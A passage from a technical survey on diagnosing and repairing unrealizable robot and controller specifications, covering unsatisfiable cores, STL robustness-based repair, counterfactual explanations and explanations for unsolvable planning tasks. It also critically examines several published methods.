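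The software removes time by a process called unrolling, which gives each proposition a separate copy for each step. The variable $r_K^0$ means that the robot is in the kitchen at step 0, and $r_K^1$ means that it is there at step 1. Unrolling also copies a rule that begins with "always" once for each step, and "next" refers to the copy for the following step.

Take a robot with three orders: "Start in the kitchen", "Avoid the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". Unrolled at step 0, they become

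$$r_K^0 \,\land\, \neg r_K^0 \,\land\, cam^1.$$

The first two parts contradict each other, and the solver returns only those. The software records which sentence produced which clause, so it can highlight the first two orders and leave out the one about the camera. Other deadlocks take longer to appear, so the software unrolls one step further at a time. If an unsatisfiable specification has a deadlock, this process is certain to reach a contradiction.

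For livelock, the software unrolls the rules for a chosen number of steps and requires the robot to be at its goal on the last step. In the example, the robot starts in the kitchen, must avoid the west hall and must patrol room r3, which it can reach only through the west hall. The core maps back to these three orders. It also contains movement rules derived from the map, but these don't correspond to any of the user's sentences. To see the conflict from the highlighted orders, a reader must already know that the west hall is the only way to r3.

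Maoz and Shalom found a related problem in specifications that engineers write directly. In their language, Spectra, an engineer can define auxiliary variables, each with its own rules. Suppose $b$ must be true at the start and must always equal $a$, but the rules in the definition of $a$ make $a$ false at the start. A search that considers only the stated requirements returns the two requirements on $b$, which do not conflict without the definition of $a$. Maoz and Shalom therefore include the rules inside definitions in the search.

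### A person appears in region r5

An unrealizable specification needs a further step because the robot could still succeed in some circumstances. If the solver can choose the sensor readings, it will pick favourable ones and report no conflict. Trying every possible sequence of readings would avoid this, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Raman and Kress-Gazit instead take the readings from the counterstrategy, which already contains moves that defeat the robot.

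Their example has four sentences:

1. The robot starts in region r5 with its camera on.
2. If it senses a person, it must not be in r5.
3. If it senses a person, it must stay where it is.
4. It always keeps its camera on.

The counterstrategy is to switch on the "person" sensor at the next step. With $p$ for "the robot senses a person", the software fixes $p^1$ as true and builds a formula for one step:

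$$r_5^0 \land cam^0 \land p^0 \land p^1 \land cam^1 \land map^0 \land (p^1 \rightarrow \neg r_5^1) \land \big(p^1 \rightarrow (r_5^1 \leftrightarrow r_5^0)\big).$$

$map^0$ stands for the rules of movement, and the last part is the portion of sentence 3 that concerns r5. Since $p^1$ is true, sentence 2 implies $\neg r_5^1$. But sentence 3 makes $r_5^1$ equal to $r_5^0$, and $r_5^0$ is true, so the robot would have to be both in r5 and out of it at the same step. The solver's core consists of $r_5^0$, $p^1$ and the two rules about people. The core excludes the camera and the map because they play no part in the contradiction.

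The formula covers only the last step before the deadlock, which was enough here because the robot started in r5. Suppose the robot had instead started in the next room, and another rule sent it into r5 whenever an alarm rang. If the alarm rings and a person then appears, the robot reaches the same deadlock and the solver returns the same two rules. But the robot could obey those two rules by staying out of r5. The alarm rule is therefore also part of the conflict, but it can't be found with a formula that covers only the last step.

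### Unrolling too few steps

The corridor robot is an example of livelock. While the environment keeps the "person" sensor on, region r5 is closed to the robot and it cannot travel the length of its building. This constant reading is a countertrace, a fixed sequence of sensor readings that keeps the robot from its goal however it responds. The software adds the countertrace to the formula, unrolls the rules for $d$ steps and requires the robot to be at the goal at step $d$.

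The resulting formula is contradictory for every $d$, but the reason changes. Raman and Kress-Gazit report that the robot cannot reach the goal in eight steps or fewer even if it may enter r5. When $d$ is 8 or less, the core that the solver returns therefore contains only the map, which shows that the goal is too far away to reach in $d$ steps. This is irrelevant to the problem, since the robot has unlimited time. The core includes the rule about people in r5 only when $d$ is at least 9.

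They have no efficient way to find the shortest unrolling that gives a meaningful core. The number of distinct states is an upper limit, but usually far too large to be practical. For the unsatisfiable examples, they used 15 steps unless stated otherwise. For countertraces, they suggest using the greatest distance between any two states of the counterstrategy. This rule of thumb fails in the corridor example. The counterstrategy has four states in a row, one for each room the robot can still visit, so the greatest distance is 3 and the solver would identify the map as the cause of the conflict.

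The method also depends on a countertrace. If the environment's moves vary with the robot's, the formula must also describe the paths through the counterstrategy, and Raman and Kress-Gazit found that the core then often consisted of those descriptions.

For such cases they use a slower method that always works. It starts with the goal that the robot cannot reach and all the rules that apply at every step. The software removes one rule and checks whether the rest is achievable. If it is, the software puts the rule back. If not, it discards the rule. After one pass through the rules, the goal and the remaining rules form a core. This method doesn't require choosing a number of steps, but it does require a full realizability check for each rule. The worst-case time of a check grows with the cube of the number of states. Adding an on-off sensor doubles the number of states, so the worst case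 takes eight times as long.

The paper demonstrates the improvement on two specifications for a robot in a house. In the first, the robot carries hazardous items to the porch and drops them there. It may be on the porch only if it is carrying an item. If it senses a person, it must radio for help and stay where it is. It can therefore end up on the porch with the radio on and an item to drop, and it can neither stay nor leave. The group's earlier software highlighted every starting condition and every rule that applies at each step. The new version highlights a much smaller set of sentences, and removing any one of them makes the specification achievable.

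In the second example, the robot has to get from the deck to the porch. It must keep out of the kitchen if it senses a person and out of the living room if it senses a fire. The earlier software again highlighted all the rules, while repeated checks left only the goal and the rules that keep the robot from reaching it. Each check took about 5 milliseconds. Most calls to the SAT solver took less than 1 millisecond, though in one variant of the "Follow me" example they took about 60 seconds each. Raman and Kress-Gazit left a systematic comparison of the two approaches for future work.

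### Faster searches

Cimatti and colleagues also searched by removing requirements one at a time. Könighofer (2009) removes output signals as well as requirements, which shows which of the system's own variables matter to the conflict. It also replaces the one-at-a-time search with delta debugging, a technique for isolating the part of an input that makes a program fail. Delta debugging splits the requirements into two halves and tests whether either half is unrealizable alone. If one is, the search discards the other. If neither is, it divides the set into smaller parts and tests each part, as well as the set with that part removed. The number of checks grows logarithmically with the number of requirements in the best case and quadratically in the worst.

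Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2013), in *Debugging Formal Specifications*, compared delta debugging with removing one element at a time on 30 faulty versions of two hardware specifications, which had between 90 and 6,004 properties. Delta debugging was 157 times faster in total. For the largest specification, it took 238 seconds to find a core of seven elements, counting both requirements and signals. It was slower on one family of faults, which also produced the largest core, with 49 elements. The run on the biggest member of that family had not finished after 40,000 seconds.

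Maoz and Shalom's algorithm QuickCore uses the structure of GR(1). Checks run much faster with fewer "always eventually" goals, so QuickCore reduces those first, then the rules that apply at every step, and finally the starting conditions. On the student specifications that had taken delta debugging more than 100 seconds, QuickCore was typically more than 60 times faster. It was somewhat slower on the quickest specifications, but those took at most a tenth of a second. The cores contained a little under a fifth of the requirements, roughly 5 out of 25.

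### A repair has to break every core

A core can mislead someone who treats it as the whole problem. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a controller for two philosophers at a table. The philosophers may not eat at the same time ($g_1$), and each must eventually eat if hungry ($g_2$ and $g_3$). The engineer runs a simulation, sees a philosopher eat poisoned food, and adds a requirement that nobody may eat if the food is always poisoned ($g_4$). This makes the specification unrealizable, because the environment can keep both philosophers hungry and the food poisoned.

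There are two cores, $\{g_2, g_4\}$ and $\{g_3, g_4\}$. An engineer who sees only the first might give up $g_2$, but the second philosopher's requirement, $g_3$, would still conflict with $g_4$. A successful repair must change at least one requirement in every core. A set that contains at least one requirement from each core is called a hitting set, and the minimal ones here are $\{g_4\}$ and $\{g_2, g_3\}$. The second is the sensible choice if the engineer rewrites $g_2$ and $g_3$ so that a hungry philosopher eventually eats unless the food is poisoned. A person still has to decide how to rewrite the requirements, because the analysis only identifies which ones to change.

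A specification usually has more than one core. Of the 40 student specifications, 28 did, and 4 had at least 100. Maoz and Shalom wrote a second algorithm, Punch, to find them all. It finds one core, then removes each of that core's members from the full specification in turn. If the remaining requirements are achievable, the removed member belongs to every core. If not, they contain another core, and Punch continues searching there. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, but Punch found all the cores for 36 of the 40 specifications within ten minutes.

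The requirements that all cores share are useful to know even without the full list, because any repair that changes only one requirement must change one of these. In the lift example, only Wait is in all six cores, so letting the lift go up without a call is the only single change that resolves every conflict. Könighofer and colleagues computed such single-requirement repairs directly, which gave 37% fewer candidates than listing the members of one core but took 4.7 times as long.

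*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) repairs a specification automatically by collecting its cores and removing a minimal hitting set from its requirements. It also reports that the implementation of Punch may return sets that are not minimal, although every core in Maoz and Shalom's own tests had passed an automatic check. For tasks that end, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) assigns a value to each requirement and tries combinations, from the most valuable down, until it finds one that a controller can guarantee. An operator could then learn what the robot can still guarantee, as well as what it cannot do.

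### When the missing piece is an assumption

All these searches for cores hold the assumptions fixed. Raman and Kress-Gazit treat the assumptions as an accurate account of what the designer knows about the environment. For the hospital robot, the core consists of the ban on entering the kitchen and the goal of following the person there. A user who never goes into the kitchen would rather add that fact as an assumption, but the core doesn't include this option.

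*Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2010) gives a technical reason for leaving assumptions out. Replacing any assumption with a contradiction makes the specification achievable, so every assumption would count as a possible place for a repair, and the diagnosis would be useless.

In 6 of the 30 faulty specifications in the 2013 experiments, the error was a missing assumption, so none of the requirements was wrong. The software still returned cores of 9 to 15 elements each. These were real conflicts given the remaining assumptions, but an engineer searching them for a badly written requirement would not have found one.

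### What conflicts, but not how

In the example where the robot travels from the deck to the porch, the core has three sentences: visit the porch, avoid the kitchen if there is a person, and avoid the living room if there is a fire. The specification also assumes that the robot never senses a person and a fire at the same time. The environment can still keep the robot from reaching the porch by alternating between the person and the fire. The list of sentences does not show this, so an operator who knows the assumption could reasonably conclude that one of the two rooms is always open and that the core must be a mistake.

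The lift's four-member core (Step, Wait, Call 1 and Visit 3) is even harder to understand from the list. Someone on floor 1 presses the button, so the lift has to come down. The button is still lit when the lift arrives, so Wait allows it to go up, but Step limits it to floor 2. The button then goes out, and if nobody presses another, the lift can never go on to floor 3. Step belongs to the core only because without it the lift could jump from floor 1 to floor 3 before the light went out.

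Könighofer and colleagues concede that deriving an explanation by hand from the core is "not easy" in one of their own examples, a controller that shares a data channel between two devices. The core has seven requirements, one of which does not contribute to the conflict. It is in the core only because without it the controller could force the environment to break an assumption, and would then be excused from the other requirements. The software nevertheless lists it as one of only two requirements in the original specification that an engineer could change on its own to make the specification achievable. If the change works for the same reason, it would do so by letting the controller force the environment to break an assumption.

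Their remedy is to compute a counterstrategy for the core instead of the whole specification, so that the engineer can see the environment's moves, for instance by playing against them. For one specification, this cut the number of possible situations from more than 1,000 to 43. It also let the software find a countertrace for 80% of specifications, up from 60%.

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) uses the environment's moves as the explanation. A shield is software that corrects a system's unsafe actions while it runs, and the paper covers shields whose rules can refer to unbounded quantities such as numbers. The method first looks for an unconditional strategy, a fixed list of environment moves that leads to a violation within $k$ steps whatever the system does. If the moves must depend on what the system does, the explanation is a conditional strategy.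 For the robot in r5, the unconditional strategy has one move, "a person appears", which together with the core fully explains the failure. The method covers only rules that a system can break in a finite number of steps, so it could not explain why the lift never reaches floor 3.

A core also treats every requirement as something to keep or give up entirely, so "stay 2 metres away from people" and "go through the doorway" form the same core whether the doorway is ten centimetres or a metre too narrow.

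## How far is a requirement from being met, and what change would help?

Suppose the robot can only get through the doorway by passing 1.9 metres from a person. It would then miss the requirement to stay 2 metres away by 10 centimetres, and whoever set that requirement would probably relax it. If the robot had to pass at 1 metre, they might send it another way. To tell these cases apart, the analysis has to measure how far a requirement is from being met.

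### Robustness

STL, the extension of LTL used in the lidar example, provides such a measure. In STL, "stay 2 metres away for the next 5 seconds" is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}(d - 2 > 0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest person.

Every STL formula has a robustness value $\rho$, which is the margin by which the formula holds. A positive value means that the formula is true, a negative value means that it is false, and zero is the borderline. The value of a long formula comes from the values of its parts:

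- For an inequality $\mu > 0$, the robustness is the value of $\mu$ at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The route past the person at 1.9 metres therefore has a robustness of −0.1, and the route at 1 metre has −1. Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that is 1.9 metres away for half a second gets the same value as one that stays at that distance for all 5 seconds. If a formula requires both a distance limit and a speed limit, its robustness is the smaller of the two margins, even though one is in metres and the other in metres per second.

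### Two cars at a crossing

Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such margins to find out why a specification is unachievable and which numbers in it to change. In their main example, a self-driving car starts from rest 1 metre south of the centre of a crossing. Another car starts from rest 1 metre west of the centre and accelerates at 2 m/s². The two cars must never be inside a 1-metre square around the centre at the same time, and the self-driving car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². With $y$ for the position of the self-driving car, $a$ for its acceleration and $x$ for the position of the other car, the specification is

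$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(-0.5 \le y \le 0.5 \;\land\; -0.5 \le x \le 0.5\big) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}\,(1.5 \le a \le 2.5).$$

This case is simple enough to check by hand. After $t$ seconds the other car is at $x = -1 + t^2$, so it is in the square from 0.71 to 1.22 seconds. At constant acceleration the self-driving car is at $y = -1 + at^2/2$, so it enters the square after $\sqrt{1/a}$ seconds and leaves after $\sqrt{3/a}$. At the lowest permitted acceleration, it is inside from 0.82 to 1.41 seconds, and at the highest from 0.63 to 1.10. Both periods overlap the other car's, and varying the acceleration within the limits doesn't help. The best robustness the first requirement can reach is about −0.36, which means the square would have to shrink by 36 centimetres on every side.

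Larger problems need software. Ghosh and colleagues sample time at fixed intervals, here every 0.2 seconds for 10 steps. The position at each sample then depends linearly on the accelerations before it. But linear constraints can only say that several things must all hold, and the rule about the square says that at least one of four things must hold at each sample: one of the cars has not yet reached the square or has already left it. To express such choices, the encoding adds variables that can only be 0 or 1. For example, these constraints make $p$ the smallest of the margins $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$:

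$$p \le \rho_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \ge 1, \qquad \rho_i - (1 - z_i)M \;\le\; p \;\le\; \rho_i + (1 - z_i)M.$$

Here $M$ is a number much larger than any margin. If $z_i = 1$, the last constraint forces $p$ to equal $\rho_i$. If $z_i = 0$, it has no effect. At least one $z_i$ is 1, so $p$ equals one of the margins, and the first constraint prevents it from exceeding any of the others. Reversing the first constraint gives the largest margin, so the software can translate every rule for robustness this way. The result is a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial solvers can solve quickly, although the worst cases are still very slow. The car solves it for the next 10 steps, takes the first step, and then solves it again from its new position.

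### From an inconsistency to a repair

If the program has no solution, the specification is unachievable with this method of control, and the repair begins:

1. The solver returns an irreducibly inconsistent system, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed. It resembles a core, except that its members are single inequalities at single moments. A lane change in the same paper produces 39 of them.
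2. The software traces each inequality back to the part of the formula that it came from. At the crossing, it finds that the rule about the square conflicts with the limits on acceleration at the sixth step, 1.2 seconds after the start.
3. The designer can say which of these parts may change, and how reluctantly. The laws of motion may not.
4. The software loosens each constraint that may change. A constraint $f_i \le 0$ becomes $f_i \le s_i$, where the slack $s_i \ge 0$ is the amount by which the solution may break it. The solver then minimizes the total slack, with weights for the designer's preferences. If there is still no solution, another conflict remains and the process returns to step 1.
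5. The slacks become new numbers in the formula. Each limit moves by the largest slack that it needed at any sample. Alternatively, the software keeps the limit and shortens the time interval to the longest stretch that needed no slack.

Minimizing the sum of the slacks tends to concentrate the change in a few constraints, which makes the repair shorter to state.

At the crossing, the software proposes a smaller square. The southern edge moves from −0.5 to −0.24 and the eastern edge from 0.5 to 0.43, a total change of 0.33. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars will not collide and that the original requirement was too demanding. If the designer wants to keep the original square, the software instead lowers the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², which means the self-driving car lets the other car go first.

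### Between the samples

Neither repair works in continuous time. With a minimum of 0.68, the self-driving car enters the square after at most 1.213 seconds, but the other car does not leave until 1.225 seconds, so both are inside for about 12 milliseconds. The software does not detect this because it checks only at 1.2 seconds, when the self-driving car is still outside, and at 1.4 seconds, when the other car has gone. The true limit is $a = 2/3$, or about 0.67. The overlap is harmless in practice, since the self-driving car is at most 1 centimetre inside the square. Rounding the answer down to 0.66 would remove it.

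The smaller square is a more serious failure. At 1.0 second, the self-driving car is at −0.25, just short of the new southern edge. At 1.2 seconds, the other car is at 0.44, just past the new eastern edge. But both cars are inside the square for almost all of the time between these two samples, and at 1.1 seconds they are 23 centimetres apart. The model treats cars as points, but real cars would have collided. To hold at every moment, a repair of this kind would have to cut at least 0.63 metres from the square, nearly twice the published amount.

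The same problem occurs beyond the crossing example. Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, reimplemented the method and ran it 54 times on drone tasks. It finished 30 times, and in 26 of those the resulting flight broke the formula between samples. Malik's own method avoids sampling by replacing each time limit with a distance margin that the drone must have at the start, assuming the controller can maintain a certain rate of approach. It takes about a millisecond or less and produced no such violations, but it is cautious. In a test with 1,000 starting positions and speeds, it rejected 44% of those from which the task was possible. Engineers should therefore be aware that the sampled method may propose too small a repair and the geometric method a needlessly large one.

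### Changing the assumption or the requirement

In the crossing example, the specification fixed the other car's motion. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a race in which both cars start from rest and the other car may accelerate at 0 to 2 m/s², but the self-driving car at no more than 1 m/s². The requirement is that whenever the other car is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, the self-driving car is too. To make this achievable, the engineer can relax the requirement or assume that the other car accelerates less.

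To cover everything the other car might do, the software alternates between two searches. It takes a plan for the self-driving car and looks for the behaviour of the other car that gives the lowest robustness. Then it looks for a plan that copes with all the behaviours found so far. In the race, it finds that a constant acceleration of 2 defeats every plan. It lowers the assumed maximum slightly and tries again, until it reaches 1.24. (The formula printed in the paper has 1.22.)

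This answer also depends on the sampling. The self-driving car needs half a second to reach 0.5 m/s, which falls between the samples at 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The other car therefore only has to stay at or below 0.5 m/s until 0.4 seconds, which permits an acceleration of up to 1.25 m/s². In continuous time the limit is 1 m/s². A car cannot keep up with one that accelerates faster from the same start, so the published repair would have looked wrong to almost anyone if it had been put into words.

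Even with the correct number, a stronger assumption does not slow the other car down, so somebody has to check whether that car can accelerate faster than assumed, or arrange a fallback in case it does. In an example from aircraft design, a controller must restore power to an essential part of the network within 100 milliseconds of a generator failure. It has to wait for one switch to open before it closes another, and each may take up to 80 milliseconds, so the power can be off for 160. The software's two suggested repairs are to assume that the switches react within 40 milliseconds or to allow an interruption of 160. An engineer can act on either one, by looking for faster switches or by asking whether the equipment would tolerate the longer interruption.

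The weights determine whether the software changes the assumption or the requirement, and they can produce absurd repairs. In a simpler race, the specification says that if the other car starts at 0.5 m/s or more, the self-driving car must always be moving at 0.5 m/s or more. The other car starts at 0.55 m/s and the self-driving car starts from rest, so it breaks the rule immediately. When the weights are set to preserve the requirement, the software raises the threshold in the assumption to 0.56 m/s. The other car no longer reaches it, so the assumption is false and the requirement no longer applies. When the weights are set to preserve the assumption, the required speed drops to −0.01 m/s, which a parked car satisfies. Ghosh and colleagues say that their method excludes vacuous repairs, but the first of these is vacuous and the second nearly so. A third option keeps the required speed but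 applies it only from 0.6 seconds onwards, which is surely what the rule's author intended.

### A turbine in its neighbour's wake

Unlike a repair, which is a change to the specification, a counterfactual explanation is meant to identify the smallest difference that would have led to the requirement being met. Reinecke and Schupp (2026) compute these explanations for systems whose parts have separate goals and no central controller in *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction*.

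In one example, a wind turbine stands downwind of another. The wind speed is 8 units, the upwind turbine's wake reduces it by a fraction $k = 0.3$, and the downwind turbine's rotor turns 85% of what remains into output. The output is $8 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 = 4.76$, which is below the target range of 6 to 7. The downwind turbine has access to its own equations, the wind speed, and the fact that the upwind turbine controls $k$.

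The turbine first looks for a minimal correction set, also called a minimal hitting set of the cores. It may remove only statements about things its neighbours control, so the wind speed, the equations and the target stay. Here the set has one member, $k = 0.3$.

Knowing that $k$ is to blame does not yet tell the neighbour what value would do. With $k$ left open, the turbine can meet its target if

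$$\exists\, v, out:\;\; v = 8(1-k) \;\land\; out = 0.85\,v \;\land\; 6 \le out \le 7,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the wind that reaches it. Quantifier elimination is a procedure that turns a statement of the form "there are values such that…" into an equivalent one without those values. Applied to this formula, it leaves a condition on $k$ alone, $0 \le k \le 2/17$. The result is easy to confirm, since the output is $6.8(1-k)$ and this is at least 6 when $k$ is at most 2/17, or about 0.12. The upper limit of 7 never matters, because the turbine produces only 6.8 with no wake at all.

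The turbine sends this range to its neighbour. The neighbour looks for a setting within the range that also meets its own target, and replies with a new value or a refusal. Sending the whole range rather than a single value gives the neighbour as many settings as possible to choose from.

Reinecke and Schupp also link a turbine, a controller and a household in a chain. The household has three appliances, which use 2, 3 and 1.5 units of energy, and it must keep at least two running. When the wind speed falls to 6, the controller can lower the production goal without involving the household. At 3, it has to request that the household use at most 4.55 units, and the household switches off the first appliance. At 1, the household would have to stay below 2.85 units, but even the two appliances that use the least energy need 3.5 together, so it rejects the request.

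### Explanations for machines and for people

Reinecke and Schupp state that these messages pass between machines. They call the messages explanations because each one identifies the assumption responsible for the failure and gives the range that would correct it, whereas an ordinary exchange of constraints passes on only a value or a verdict. This is enough for a machine that can already interpret $k$ and change it.

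A person at the upwind turbine would need more than "$0 \le k \le 2/17$". They would need to know that their turbine is taking too much wind from the one behind it, that the loss has to fall from 30% to under 12%, which of their controls would achieve this, and how much of their own output they would lose. The person in the household is worse off, because components pass problems to each other only in terms of the variable they share, and the request that reaches the house contains only a limit on consumption. It doesn't mention that the wind has dropped, so somebody who asks why the appliance went off could learn only that the controller had requested lower consumption.

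They would also want to know how far to trust the number, because the calculation assumes that the wind speed is known exactly. If the wind drops from 8 to 7.5, the limit on $k$ halves to 1/17, and below about 7.06 the turbine would miss its target even with no wake. Reinecke and Schupp leave uncertain quantities to future work, along with networks that branch or form loops.

An explanation is actionable if the person who receives it can bring about the change it names. According to Reinecke and Schupp, *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a survey by Straub, Sihler and colleagues (2026), identified the lack of such explanations as a gap in research on systems that adjust themselves while running. The survey covered only approaches that researchers had tested empirically. There were few of these, and the tests often did not match the stated aims, especially aims such as trust and understanding.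 Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, found that most approaches were still only concepts and that there was no accepted standard for evaluating them.

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes an attempt to make explanations actionable in software for homes and offices. The software sorts possible changes into those the user can make directly, those the user can make only by triggering another automatic rule, and those the user can't control, such as the weather. It discards the last group before comparing the rest. It then ranks explanations higher if they require few changes (never more than three), involve recent causes, have few side effects or undo something unusual.

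The paper's own example shows how hard it is to suggest a change that is both correct and useful. Alice walks into her living room, which she wants dark, and finds the lamp on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m., another turns it on after sunset, and a third turns it off when the room is empty. The software discards changes to the time and the sun because Alice can't control them, and outputs the explanation "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." Alice can leave the room, but then she can't enjoy the dark. The explanation is also false under the paper's priorities. The empty-room rule has priority 3 and the two "on" rules have priorities 4 and 2, so one of the "on" rules overrides it whether higher or lower numbers take precedence. A correct explanation would have had to mention the time or the sunset, which the software had already excluded.

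Trapp and colleagues then asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, to rank explanations for six puzzling scenes. Participants liked counterfactual explanations better when they could act on them, but under time pressure they preferred a plain statement of the cause. The study did not measure whether they went on to solve the problem.

### The smallest change may be the wrong one

All these methods look for a small change, but what counts as small depends on the units. At the crossing, the software chose the smaller square because 0.33 (in metres) is a smaller number than 0.82 (in metres per second squared). If the designer had expressed acceleration as a multiple of gravity, the second change would have been 0.08, and letting the other car go first would have been the smaller repair.

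The software also cannot distinguish numbers that are preferences from numbers that describe the machine. In another case from Ghosh and colleagues, a car waits in the middle of an intersection to turn left, and the light turns red before the oncoming traffic has passed. The designers had locked the rules about traffic lights, so the software raised the limit on acceleration from 1 to 11.9 and the limit on speed from 1 to 2.42. In theory, the car now turns before the oncoming cars arrive. If the old acceleration limit reflected what the engine and tyres can do, the designers should have locked it too.

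Sometimes a repair changes the number that the task exists to achieve. Malik gives the example of a robot that must reach an area within 2 seconds and then stay there for 8. The robot needs at least 3.75 seconds to arrive, so the obvious remedy is to extend the deadline by 1.75 seconds. The reimplemented repair procedure also cuts the stay to 6.2 seconds. If the robot were disinfecting the area, it would leave too early. Malik's own procedure shortens a stay only when extending deadlines cannot solve the problem. In this example it keeps the 8 seconds but extends the deadline by 14.6 seconds.

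Several changes may also tie for smallest but have very different consequences. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, describe a car on a narrow street that has to make way for an ambulance, stay on its side of the double yellow line and keep its distance from parked vehicles. If it can't do all three, an ordinary controller finds no solution and stops, which blocks the ambulance. Their method divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable ones. The car might reach that total by crossing the line or by squeezing past a parked car. The method therefore estimates each option's risk to each road user from the probability of a collision, its severity and how vulnerable that person is. It discards an option if another is at least as good on every count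 and better on at least one. It can also consider violations slightly above the minimum, since crossing the line by a little more may be much safer for a pedestrian. The remaining options involve trade-offs between these risks, so somebody still has to decide whose risk matters more.

Some small changes are impossible. A lift might have arrived in time by going from floor 1 to floor 3 in one step, but lifts can't do that. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) therefore accepts only alternatives that satisfy background rules written in a form of LTL. In its running example, these rules exclude three of five candidates.

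Sometimes there is no smallest change. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) does not assume that there is always a single closest alternative to what happened, because temporal statements easily break that assumption. Suppose the person whom the hospital robot follows goes into the kitchen and stays there for good. The robot would have met its goal if the person had come out again and again. Once an hour would have been enough, but so would once a day, which is closer to what happened, or once a year, which is closer still. Whatever interval the software picks, a longer one is closer to what happened, so the software has to choose based on what would be useful to the person asking.

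## How can an explanation allow for what the operator already believes?

How useful an explanation is depends on what the operator already knows. For instance, only someone who knew the map could see that avoiding the west hall conflicted with patrolling room r3. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions for reaching a goal, assume that a failure puzzles a person because the person's model of the task differs from the system's or leaves something out. They also assume that an explanation should resolve the difference or supply what is missing.

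A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. A situation is a list of the facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the system can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to one where the goal is true, and a task is unsolvable if it has no plan. In the basic form of planning, nothing changes unless the system acts, so an unsolvable task corresponds to an unsatisfiable specification, not an unrealizable one.

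### A taxi for four

*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who asks for one taxi for herself and three friends. The booking service replies that this is impossible and offers two taxis. The reason is a new city rule, which the user hasn't heard of, that limits a taxi to two passengers.

They don't work through the example, but a few added details are enough to show their method. Suppose the taxi has to take all four people from the station to a theatre in one trip. A person can board only if the rule allows another passenger. Driving uses fuel, and the tank is full. The direct road is closed, but there is a detour.

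1. **List what the user may not know.** Here the designers list the passenger limit, the fuel and the road closure.
2. **Build simpler versions of the task.** To leave out the fuel, for instance, the software deletes it from the starting situation and from the preconditions and effects of every action. Three kinds of fact give $2^3 = 8$ versions, from one with all three to one with none. Deleting facts never makes a task harder, since any plan that worked before still works.
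3. **Find the simplest version that is already unsolvable.** With none of the three facts, the taxi picks everyone up and drives off. Adding the fuel, the closure or both still leaves a plan. Adding the limit alone does not, so the user needs to hear about the limit and nothing else.
4. **Find the subgoals.** An unsolvable version has no plans to learn from, so the software goes back to a simpler version that has some. It looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point. Without the limit, every plan has one person on board, then two, three and four, and then arrives.
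5. **Name the first subgoal that fails.** With the limit restored, the taxi can have two people on board but never three.

The explanation is then that a taxi may carry at most two passengers, so this one can never carry three. The software has to test the subgoals in sequence because some are achievable separately but not together. For example, a taxi with fuel for one journey could reach either of two addresses, but not both.

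Sometimes the user needs more than one fact. Suppose there were no limit, and the tank held enough fuel for the direct road but not for the detour. Neither the fuel level nor the closure alone would make the task unsolvable, so the explanation would have to include both.

The method also answers "Why don't you…?" questions. In another of the paper's examples, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, and reports that it can't. A mission controller asks why it doesn't collect the rock at point P4 and the soil at P7. The software adds this suggestion to the task as a constraint and goes through the same steps. The controller might not know which routes are passable, or whether the rover can collect rock, collect soil or store samples. Only the routes matter here, so the explanation is that some of them are impassable and the rover therefore can't reach P4.

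### Forty tasks and two surveys

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from each of eight standard planning domains, with three to eight kinds of fact that a user might not know. It explained all 40 tasks within the 100-minute limit. The average time ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for a rover with too little energy.

The size of an explanation is the number of places in the task description where the relevant facts appear. In the satellite tasks this was 6, compared with 44 for everything the user might not know. In two of the three domains taken from a competition on unsolvable tasks, the explanation was over 90% of the size of the full description, and in one of these it averaged 843 items out of 881. Even the simplest unsolvable version of a task can therefore be too large for a person to take in.

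They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, which explanations they preferred. The workers read a dialogue in which Bob has planned a roundabout route for a package, by several trucks and a train, and Alice asks why it can't go by plane. In all three versions of his answer, Bob says that the trucks are short of fuel. The first version adds that the package can't get to the airport, the second adds this and one plan that fails, and the third adds only three plans that fail. Of 39 valid responses, 37 favoured a version that said the package couldn't get to the airport, including 20 that favoured the one with no failed plan.

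In the other survey, the last option was a single failed plan. Of 60 valid responses, 75% favoured an answer that named the subgoal, including 44% who wanted the failed plan as well. This support is weaker than it looks, because two of the three options named the subgoal and people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time. Both surveys also measured what people liked, not whether they understood the problem better.

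### Excuses

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) took a different approach. They worked with a household robot whose vision system often missed objects, which left the robot without a plan, and they wanted it to tell the user why. Their software looks for an "excuse", a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. An excuse is a counterfactual explanation, like those in the previous section, but it changes facts instead of numbers in a specification.

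In their example, a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. Door 1 leads there and door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Many changes would help, so the paper sets conditions on what counts as an excuse and which excuses are better:

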